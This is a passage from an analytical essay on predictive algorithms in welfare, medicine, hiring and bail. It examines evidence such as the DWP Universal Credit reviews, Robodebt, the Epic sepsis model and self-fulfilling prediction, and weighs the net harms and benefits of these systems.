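6. A real chance to challenge decisions takes staff and time, which reduces the promised savings.
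7. People adapt to the measure. COMPAS has asked defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and most can guess the safe answer.

The third and fourth flaws can also affect systems whose outcome is a physical illness. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside the company checked it. An independent test on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

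Wang and colleagues found some evidence of each flaw in all eight systems. They concluded that developers and the organisations that use these systems should have to justify them, whereas until now civil society groups have had to prove harm case by case. They wrote 27 questions that a developer should answer before deployment. Developers have more to justify when the stakes are high, when the system imposes a burden such as detention, and when people cannot go elsewhere, so a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday has little to justify.

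The evidence is less uniform than this summary suggests. The researchers chose prominent systems, which often become prominent because of a scandal. They had only partial or circumstantial evidence for well over half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, partly because companies disclose so little. The 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but the abstract of the 2024 version makes the narrower claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms because of its problems.

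Most of the seven flaws also affect the alternatives to software. A judge who decides on bail also makes predictions, but from fewer cases and with no stated target. Fixed rules also use proxies. For example, a prisoner in Louisiana can complete the required hours of pre-release programming without being ready for release. If every method has these flaws, finding them in software does not show that software is worse. Software also has the advantage that people can measure its errors, and changing the outcome a model predicts is probably easier than retraining thousands of doctors.

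Kleinberg and colleagues, who favour predictive tools, proposed withholding hip and knee replacements from the patients most likely to die within a year. Reassigning the riskiest tenth of the operations would avoid 10,512 futile ones and postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that for every futile operation avoided, nearly four people would wait because of a wrong prediction. But the operations would go to other patients who are more likely to live long enough to benefit, so the ratio does not show whether patients as a whole would gain or lose. That depends on how much each group benefits from surgery, which the model did not predict.

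Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, but they also suggest alternatives besides unaided judgement, such as lotteries among qualified applicants and simple priority categories like those for the first COVID-19 vaccines. People could understand and debate a rule that put nurses first. Aid programmes face a similar choice between selecting individuals by prediction and helping whole districts or schools. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which selecting individuals does better only when inequality between the districts or schools is low and the budget is high.

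The objection therefore seems to rule out a general presumption that prediction is worse, but not a demand for evidence. People who want to replace a board with a score are proposing the change and usually have the data, so it is reasonable to ask them to show that the score tracks what the board was supposed to decide and that using it improves decisions.

### Scoring empathy, remorse and character

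Unlike crimes and illnesses, empathy, remorse and honesty leave almost no records, so a developer who wants to score them has to create an outcome for the model to predict. One way is to copy human raters, as Lira and colleagues did in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023). Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 applicants' essays and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, including leadership and prosocial purpose (a wish to help others). Language models trained to reproduce these marks then scored 309,594 applicants. Adding all the scores to other information about the applicants improved predictions of who would graduate within six years.

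HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments to employers, has used a different method for its custom assessments. About 400 people who already do the job take the assessment, and the model learns which answers go with good results on some measure of performance. Nobody has to label anyone as empathetic. If the measure is sales, however, the model will favour whatever the best sellers have in common, which may or may not include kindness to customers. Wang and colleagues point out that such a model also learns only from people the employer chose to hire. The third and oldest method, the questionnaire, scores people's descriptions of themselves, as in the question about the hungry thief.

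Psychologists judge such tests by reliability and validity. A test is reliable if it gives a person about the same score each time when nothing relevant has changed. It is valid for a purpose to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores the way that purpose requires. A bathroom scale may be reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height. A test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The essay scores have some validity for predicting graduation, but that does not show that a high scorer is kind.

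Some commercial tools have failed the easier test of reliability. Rhea and colleagues (2022) audited Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that infer personality from CVs and online profiles. Crystal often gave the PDF and plain-text versions of the same CV different personality scores. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, which scored personality from video. Its scores changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared behind the speaker.

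Validity is harder to check. Suppose a hospital wants empathetic nurses and buys a tool that learned from recruiters' yes-or-no labels (the numbers here are invented). The tool matches the recruiters 90% of the time, and the vendor advertises 90% accuracy. But the recruiters' labels match what patients later experience only 65% of the time. Of 1,000 applicants, the tool agrees with the recruiters about 900. If the two kinds of error are independent, the recruiters are right about 65% of these, or 585 people. The tool disagrees with them about the other 100. With only two possible labels, it is right whenever they are wrong, which adds 35. It therefore matches patients' experience for 620 people:

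0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62, or 62%.

Copying the recruiters perfectly would raise the tool's agreement with patients only to 65%. If the recruiters' labels matched patients 85% of the time, the same imperfect tool would reach 78%, so improving the labels would help far more here than improving the model. With the current labels, if the tool's errors are not independent of the recruiters' errors, the result could be anywhere from 55%, if the tool departs from the recruiters only when they are right, to 75%, if it departs only when they are wrong. The average can also hide systematic errors. If recruiters mistake shyness or a foreign accent for coldness, the tool will learn to do the same. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that even labels that are more than 90% accurate can distort researchers' conclusions.

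Patients' experience is also a proxy, though a closer one. Patients disagree with one another, and a nurse on a badly understaffed ward may seem cold to all of them.

Tools that infer emotions from faces rest on a further assumption, that an expression reveals what a person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019), a review of the research, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also express these emotions in many other ways, which vary with culture, situation and person, and the same scowl may mean anger, concentration or a stomach ache. Software may therefore detect a scowl correctly but be wrong to report anger. HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021 after public criticism, and the EU has since banned most emotion inference at work and in education.

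People are not good at this either. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of experiments on lie detection found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The legal scholar Susan Bandes found no evidence that anyone can accurately judge remorse from how a defendant looks in court, although these judgements strongly influence sentences. This weakens the case for leaving them to judges and parole boards, but it also means developers have no reliable human judgements to train a model on. A model trained on past judgements of remorse would learn what convinced the people who made them. Researchers can get true labels for lies by telling volunteers when to lie, but they have no equivalent way to label remorse over a real crime.

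Complaints about these tools often come from people whose manner differs from the norm. In 2024 the ACLU asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consulting firm that marketed its hiring tests as free of bias. Aon's personality test scored traits such as liveliness and emotional awareness, and the ACLU argued that these overlap with characteristics of autism and some mental health conditions. In March 2025 the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had passed over for promotion after a HireVue interview. She had asked for human captioning and, according to the complaint, did not get it. Her feedback included advice to practise active listening. HireVue called the complaint baseless and said that Intuit had not used its AI assessment in her case. If that is correct, the case is not evidence about the scoring software,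 but it still shows how easily an employer can end up judging a candidate's hearing when it means to judge her character.

Outsiders have had trouble settling such disputes. HireVue released an audit of its assessments in 2020, but anyone who downloaded it had to agree not to quote or share the findings without permission.

### What structured scoring can and cannot support

Vendors reasonably reply that ordinary interviews are poor. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an impression. In a structured one, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. Sackett and colleagues (2022) combined decades of research and estimated a correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect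 one. Software asks everyone the same questions, and it has no fatigue or personal school ties to influence its scoring.

HireVue's reported AUCs range from 0.68 to 0.81. Wang and colleagues mock the accompanying claim that anything above 0.60 separates good performers from poor ones fairly well, but an unstructured interview would do no better than 0.60. If scores follow a normal distribution and the better half of employees is compared with the worse half, the correlation of 0.19 for unstructured interviews corresponds to an AUC of slightly under 0.6, and the 0.42 for structured interviews to about 0.7. By that rough comparison, HireVue's figures would match or beat a structured interview, provided they hold up in independent tests on applicants rather than existing staff.

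A large field experiment supports part of the vendors' case. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the AI did not decide who was empathetic. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. The AI collected better information, or at least information that recruiters could use better.

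Much of the benefit comes from the structure, and a hospital doesn't need a black box for that. It could ask every applicant for a nursing job how they would tell a frightened patient about a delayed operation, and have two trained people score the answers against a published scale. It could then check those scores against patients' reports a year later. Software might help by recording answers or flagging where the two scorers disagree. An employer who only wants to know who will stay for a year can test a black-box model against that outcome. But evidence about staff turnover would not support a rejection letter that cites a lack of empathy.

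A valid score may become invalid once people know about it. Lira and colleagues trained their models on essays that applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed. An applicant can now ask a chatbot for an essay that expresses prosocial purpose, and a prisoner with a tablet and some coaching could ask one for a letter of apology to the parole board.

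## How an accurate and fast system can cause net harm

The second premise of the argument for deployment is that acting on a score leaves people better off if the score measures what the decision is about and continues to do so after people learn how it works. This depends on how officials use the predictions and on who is harmed by the wrong ones.

### Harm compared with what

A system causes net harm if it does more harm than good compared with what would have happened without it. Without the system, officials might check every claim by hand, check a few at random, use an older score or check nothing. The system may be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another, so anyone who says that it does good or harm has to say what it replaces.

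The benefits usually include savings in money and staff time, quicker decisions and avoiding mistakes that people would have made. Among the harms, the two types of error should be counted separately because they differ in size and affect different people. A family may miss its rent if a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, while an overlooked overpayment costs each taxpayer a little. People also spend time finding documents, waiting for money during reviews and going through appeals, which cost the office money too. Distress and lost dignity are hard to value in money, but leaving them out has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

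When an office stops an overpayment, the treasury gains roughly what the claimant loses. Most people would still call this a good result if the claimant had no right to the money, but it is mainly a transfer, so the amount saved doesn't measure the total good done.

In an invented example, an office pays 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its new system is 90% accurate on both wrong and correct claims, so it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong claims and 9,800 of the 98,000 correct ones. About 84% of its flags are mistaken. Each true flag brings a gain of £1,000, and each false one does £200 worth of harm, perhaps through a late payment and time spent on the phone. The gains total £1.8 million and the harm totals £1.96 million, so the system does £160,000 of net harm.

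| | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Gain | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 11,600 random checks | 232 | 11,368 | £232,000 | £2,273,600 | –£2,041,600 |
| The system | 1,800 | 9,800 | £1,800,000 | £1,960,000 | –£160,000 |

The system is far better than random checks but still £160,000 worse than no checks. The 200 wrong claims it misses don't count against it in the comparison with no checks, because an office that checked nothing would have missed them too. They would count if the alternative were careful checking by hand.

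The result is sensitive to every number in it. The system breaks even when each false flag causes about £184 of harm (£1,800,000 / 9,800), so whether to use it depends on whether a mistaken review harms a claimant by slightly more or slightly less than that. The system would also roughly break even if 2.2% of claims were wrong instead of 2%. If staff could clear half of the false flags from records they already held, before writing to the claimant, the harm would fall to £980,000. The office would then come out £820,000 ahead, less the cost of the extra staff time, without any change to the model.

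### The Universal Credit reviews

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* describes a real case with a similar structure. The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. The model helps to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which claimants have to show again that they are entitled to their payments. DWP staff then decide whether anything is wrong. The department keeps some of the selection criteria secret, arguing that publishing them would help people cheat.

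The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. In Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, the group says claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier, and may lose their benefit if they fail. It wants the department to review each claimant at most once a year and to explain why it chose them.

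The 21% matches the department's own records. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews up to the end of March 2025, of which 243,600 found something incorrect. These reviews took place before the 2026 trial came to light, so the figure cannot be read as the new model's error rate. It also includes underpayments, where the review may leave the claimant better off. The share of reviews that found something incorrect fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to more than 900,000. This may be because the programme had already reviewed the claims most likely to contain errors.

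As the invented example shows, net harm depends on the amounts involved, so it can't be inferred just from most reviews finding nothing. DWP credits the reviews of 2024–25 with savings of £901 million, or about £4,800 for each incorrect claim, far more than the £1,000 assumed above. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026) of a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department plans to spend £300–400 million a year on the programme. If the reviews of 2024–25 cost that much, the net saving was £501–601 million, or roughly £680–£820 for each of the 735,830 reviews that found nothing. By this rough estimate, the reviews did net harm only if the average harm to those claimants was greater than that.

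The savings figure is less certain than it looks because it includes future overpayments that DWP assumes would have continued. The return also seems to be well below what the department hoped for. Sir Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, told MPs that the reviews had initially returned £7 for every £1 spent, but later corrected this to say that the department had *expected* such a return. Savings of £901 million on spending of £300–400 million would be a return of about £2.25 to £3 for every £1.

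These harms vary so much between people that an average of several hundred pounds may also be a poor measure of them. A review is a nuisance for many people, but *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) describes a claimant who says the department kept reviewing her claim although it knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account doesn't show that a model selected her, and no one yet knows how common such experiences are. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, is based on interviews with 22 claimants, which can show what goes wrong but not how often.

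The department replies that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, that its staff make every decision and that it supports vulnerable claimants. The problem it is trying to solve is real. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending in 2025–26, or £6.7 billion. (This is a share of the money and not of the claims, so it does not correspond to the 2% in the example.)

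A better defence of the model is that the reviews will happen with or without it, but this holds only if the model doesn't lead DWP to carry out more of them. Suppose DWP carries out a million reviews a year regardless, and the model raises the share that find an error from 20% to 30%. Then 100,000 fewer people with correct claims go through a review, which is a clear gain for claimants as well as the treasury. But if better selection persuades the department to fund two million reviews, 1.4 million people with correct claims will face one, compared with 800,000 before.

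DWP has not published figures that would show how well the trial is working. An MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals proved right. According to the answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the trial, because a case review is not a fraud investigation, but it does not give the trial's outcomes.

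The record of an earlier model is not encouraging. Since 2021, DWP has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are loans that cover the wait for a first Universal Credit payment. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department did not say whether this exceeded the cost of the software. A spokesperson called the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk", which may be true, but a threefold improvement on a small number can still be worth less than the software costs.

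The department's own fairness analysis, which Trendall also describes, found that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, but staff were less likely to reject them once flagged. Older claimants were therefore wrongly flagged more often. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected both groups at the same rate after a flag, so on this evidence the extra flags were no less accurate. The harm from a false flag is limited in one respect, because according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, someone who is refused an advance can ask again, and the refusal does not end the underlying claim.

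False positives matter much less when a flag leads to help. DWP has another model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* cites the department's own estimate that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the work of 49 full-time staff. A parent who was going to pay anyway loses a few minutes to an unnecessary call, so even a fairly inaccurate model could do net good.

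### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the benefits example, a careful office could discover the harm by counting its false flags. Sometimes, though, the usual performance measures improve because people are being harmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. A medical centre offers palliative radiotherapy, which can relieve or slow an incurable cancer but has side effects. The centre wants to treat fewer people, so it decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to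 radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the people it was helping.

An example with invented numbers can show what happens to the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random survivor above a random patient who died. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and at first it treats them all. Fifty of the fast group and 70 of the slow group survive six months, so there are 120 survivors and 80 deaths, or 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,500 of these pairs (70 × 50) correctly, because the survivor had the slow tumour and the patient who died had the fast one. Another 4,600 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60.

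The centre now stops treating the fast group, and the number of survivors in that group falls from 50 to 30. Nothing changes for the slow group. There are now 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which give 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 4,900 of them correctly (70 × 70) and ties on 4,200. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000, or 0.70. This higher AUC makes the model appear to have improved, even though 20 more people have died.

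van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two properties separately. A model with a given treatment threshold is *harmful* to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. It is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. Their main result is that some models are both, even in a very simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the one relevant feature of the patient each have only two values.

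The result assumes that doctors treated everybody or nobody before the model arrived, that they treat only one of two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat the group with the better outlook, and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of the good outcome, the AUC cannot fall. The policy causes harm when it withdraws the treatment from a group that was benefiting from it. The proof does not depend on how well the model predicted beforehand, so a high AUC on past data offers no protection against this harm.

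The AUC can also fall when a policy helps patients. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone with a condition such as high blood pressure, and now withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook for whom it was doing more harm than good. Those patients live longer than before, so the gap in outcomes between them and the other patients narrows and the AUC falls. A hospital that saw only the falling AUC might withdraw a policy that was saving lives. By contrast, in simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1.

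In the example, checking calibration reveals a problem at first, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. But the paper proves that a model which changes who gets treatment can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if the treatment makes no difference to the people whose treatment changed. Perfectly stable calibration is therefore a sign that the model has not helped patients. Retraining the model on recent data, the usual response to poor calibration, makes matters worse. The new version correctly predicts 30% survival for untreated fast-growing tumours, so the check no longer shows a problem and the centre continues to withhold the treatment.

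The setting is deliberately simple. Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, and the proofs do not cover models with many inputs or doctors who do not follow the threshold. The result still shows that good prediction does not guarantee good outcomes.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses employment offices that predict who will be out of work for a long time. Some policymakers want to withhold training places from the people at highest risk because they will supposedly fail anyway. Swiss data suggest that these people had been less likely to get the most effective courses, even though they would have benefited most. If the office refuses them training again, most will stay unemployed and the prediction will look right.

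A prediction can also become wrong because people act on it. A model trained on pneumonia patients from Pittsburgh rated those with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to send such patients home would have taken away the care that had kept their risk low. That mistake would at least show up in the data as unexpected deaths, whereas the unemployment figures would appear to confirm the prediction.

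Both papers recommend predicting what will happen to a person with the treatment and what will happen without it. In the cancer example, this would give 50% and 30% for the fast group, which would make the value of treating them obvious. These estimates are harder to produce than ordinary predictions because they need either a good randomised trial or records detailed enough to account for why some people got the treatment and others did not.

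### What speed adds

Speed increases the effect of everything a system does, including its mistakes. Suppose an office misreads a rule and nobody notices for six weeks. An official who decides 100 cases a week will apply the mistake to 600 people, while software that handles 20,000 a week will apply it to 120,000. Appeals may reveal the mistake, but they take about as long to arrive however quickly the office made its decisions. Officials also tend to make different mistakes, so a claimant refused by one may do better with another, whereas the software applies the same mistake to everyone.

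Quick decisions are valuable, especially to people waiting for money. Once an office admits that its software is wrong, it can also correct every future case at once, which is faster than changing the habits of several hundred staff. But the errors continue until someone admits them, and the best-documented example of this delay is from Australia.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed benefit overpayments. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, sets out the scheme's history. People on benefits had to declare their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depended on those earnings. The tax office, however, held annual figures. When the two did not match, staff had traditionally investigated, obtaining payslips or contacting the employer if necessary. Under Robodebt,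 the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation. If the person did not give one, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

The method could produce a debt for someone who had declared everything correctly. For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, with no earnings. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The method applies that average to all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she truthfully declared nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with a steady income, which people who need benefits for part of a year do not have.

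Robodebt was inaccurate as well as fast. The tax office's figures were mostly right and the software's arithmetic was correct, but the scheme wrongly treated a person's average income over a year as their actual income in each fortnight. The law did not allow this either. Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department kept sending letters and did not challenge those rulings. A challenge would have led to a public decision on the whole scheme.

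At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. Automation removed a slow and expensive human check, in which staff would have noticed that the fortnightly figures were wrong. The people who received the letters now had to do that checking themselves. Many paid debts they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise. Others had the money taken from their tax refunds, or heard from debt collectors before they knew of any debt.

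Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was not valid. The government stopped relying on averages soon afterwards. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

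The Royal Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. The government had expected the scheme to save billions. By the commission's account, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million, not counting the distress it caused.

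Robodebt involved no machine learning, though it is sometimes cited as a warning about artificial intelligence, and anyone could have followed the calculation if the department had explained it. It is weak evidence against accurate systems, but much stronger evidence about what happens when an agency automates accusations and leaves the accused to check them.

### Replacing bail judges in simulation

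The most impressive evidence for premise 2 comes from bail decisions. When American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they mainly have to predict whether the person will miss court or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on whether algorithms would do better.

In the best-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City records and simulated letting it choose which defendants to release. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the city had jailed the same number of people, crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) could have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Both gains were possible while also reducing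 racial disparities.

The study suggests that the judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their standards more consistently.

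A simulation like this has to overcome two problems. The first is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, and they may differ from released defendants in ways that the judge saw but the data don't record. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing judges, since the court assigned cases to them more or less at random. Lenient judges release many people like those whom strict judges jail, and the behaviour of those released shows what the strict judges' defendants might have done. The researchers had to try different assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The second problem is that judges may care about things besides risk, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing bail, where the law told judges to consider little besides risk, and by checking that the gains remained when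 they accounted for employment and marital status.

Later work supports a more limited conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data using weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occurred was an improvement whatever one's priorities. But whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how one weighed jailing people needlessly against releasing people who then offend.

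The algorithm also has to be a good one. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, and found that following its recommendations would have led to more errors and needlessly harsh bail conditions. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence to a Virginia sentencing tool and found that it would lead to fewer people in prison, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal justice tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most defendants will therefore not be assessed by the kind of system that did so well in the New York simulation.

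All these simulations also assume that courts would follow the algorithm and that nothing else would change. In practice judges often override it, and in the first randomised field trial, giving judges the scores made no significant difference to their errors. Police and prosecutors might also change their behaviour once they knew how the formula worked. The measured outcomes share the weaknesses of arrest records as a proxy for crime, and the simulations don't count the harm of losing the chance to speak to the person who decides. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to defend unaided judges as the safe choice. If the simulations are even half right, New York jailed thousands of people it could have released without harming anyone.

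### Evidence of benefit

A simulation can show that a system is worth trying, but finding out whether it helps requires comparing what happens to people with and without it. Comparing the years before and after deployment is unreliable because other things change too. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending in a year, according to the National Audit Office, but the government was also expanding its counter-fraud teams and case reviews and had passed a new law against benefit fraud. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that a model reduced overpayments.

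van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance determines which doctors or clinics get the model, and the researchers then compare the health of all their patients. Randomising whole clinics prevents a doctor who has seen the model's output for one patient from carrying its lessons over to the next. Welfare offices could do something similar. DWP could select half of its reviews with the new model and half with the existing method, and compare how many payment errors each half finds. To estimate net harm, it would also have to follow the people whose claims turned out to be correct and record stopped payments, hours spent, complaints, appeals and effects on health. An agency that only counts the errors it finds will never see most of the harm, since by definition it falls on people whose files contain no error.

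A trial has to measure the outcome that matters and run long enough to detect it, which is expensive for rare harms such as suicide. But its results are much easier to interpret than an AUC. If the medical centre in the cancer example had tried its model in a random half of its clinics, about 120 of every 200 patients would have survived in the clinics without the model, compared with about 100 of every 200 in the clinics with it. Where a trial is impossible, smaller studies may be the best option.

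## Empathy in the person who decides

A trial can show whether people end up better off with a system than without it, but a count of outcomes would miss other things a decision can lack, such as an understanding of why someone did what she did. Under Premise 3 of the argument for deployment, a decision loses nothing it needs when no person judges the case. People who reject this premise often say that software has no empathy. That may be true, but whether it matters depends on what they mean by empathy and what they expect it to do.

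### Three kinds of empathy and two uses for it

Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts, which *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) calls cognitive, emotional and motivational. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks or feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring enough to want to help. Suppose a claimant misses an appointment at a benefits office because her son is in hospital. An official may realise that she was too frightened to think of phoning, may feel some of her fear, and may want things to turn out well for her. Any of these can occur without the others. A con man may understand his victims perfectly without caring about them, and a kind official may badly misread someone from another culture.

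Empathy can do two jobs in a decision. One is to find facts and excuses that the record leaves out. The claimant's file shows only a missed appointment, and an official who tries to imagine her week may ask the question that brings up the hospital. He needs understanding for this, and enough concern to bother asking, but he doesn't need to feel afraid. The other job is to give her the experience of being heard, which may matter to her even if the decision stays the same. A system might do one of these jobs well and the other badly. (Software that claims to score an applicant's own empathy raises different problems, which came up earlier.)

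### A default with an excuse

*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) uses a letter to the *Guardian*'s advice column as the central example in its case against automated judgements of people. The writer, GH, missed three payments on a student overdraft in 2016, and her bank recorded a default. She was then in an abusive and controlling relationship and had no money of her own. When her son was born, her maternity pay went straight to her partner. She later moved hundreds of miles away and could not redirect her post. When she learned of the default, she immediately began repaying it at £60 a month, but her credit score stayed low. She could not buy a home, so she and her son remained in expensive, unsuitable rented housing. The columnist, Anna Tims, replied that a credit score is a "blunt instrument" that records a default without its circumstances.

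The argument that D'Cruz and colleagues draw from the case has roughly five steps:

1. A person whom a system rates as too risky for a loan, bail or parole will take the rating as a judgement of her character, and she has an interest in that judgement being fair.
2. To judge fairly whether someone deserves trust, one has to consider her reasons and any excusing circumstance, meaning a fact that removes or lessens blame for an act, whether or not it helps predict what she will do next.
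3. A system built to forecast behaviour takes account of a circumstance only if doing so improves the forecast.
4. Recognising an excuse requires empathy, the ability to take up the other person's perspective.
5. Current AI systems do not have this ability.

They conclude that an empathetic person should take part in any decision about whether someone deserves trust, however accurate the software's forecasts are.

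The claim about reasons is the easiest to accept. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine a friend who fails to turn up at the airport because he has to take his partner to hospital with a severe allergic reaction. He broke his commitment, but he is no less trustworthy for it, and one might trust him less if he had left her to keep it. Another friend turns up only because a radio programme mentioned airports and reminded him. A record of kept and broken promises would rank the second friend above the first.

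The claim about forecasting also holds for a system trained only to forecast, as we can see with invented numbers for GH's case. A lender has 1,000 applicants with one old default each, 100 of them from when an abusive partner controlled their money. The true risk of defaulting again is 20% for the other 900. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%.

| Risk of a new default among the 100 | What a model that knows about the abuse does |
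|---|---|
| 5% | Approves them, because they are safe |
| 20% | Refuses them like everyone else, because the abuse makes no difference to the forecast |
| 30% | Refuses them, and counts the abuse against them |

The last row could arise if abusive partners often leave people with other debts. GH's excuse is equally good in all three rows. Facts can also improve a forecast without excusing anyone. D'Cruz and colleagues give the example of a model that finds people in Tottenham more likely to repay when their football team, Spurs, is winning, but a Spurs defeat would not excuse a missed payment.

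But the table also shows a limit of the argument. If the risk really is 30%, the excuse clears GH of blame without making it any easier for her to repay, and a mortgage she cannot afford could cost her the home. A lender could therefore say that it is only predicting who will repay, not judging anyone's character. D'Cruz and colleagues reply that people inevitably experience such a refusal as a judgement of character. They add that distrust can be self-fulfilling, citing an experiment by Slepian and Ames in which people tended to behave in line with how trustworthy they expected others to find them. That experiment concerned impressions of faces, which people live with all their lives, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single refusal by a bank. People can also feel judged when nobody has judged them, and the feeling is not inevitable, since few young drivers take their higher car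 insurance premiums as an accusation.

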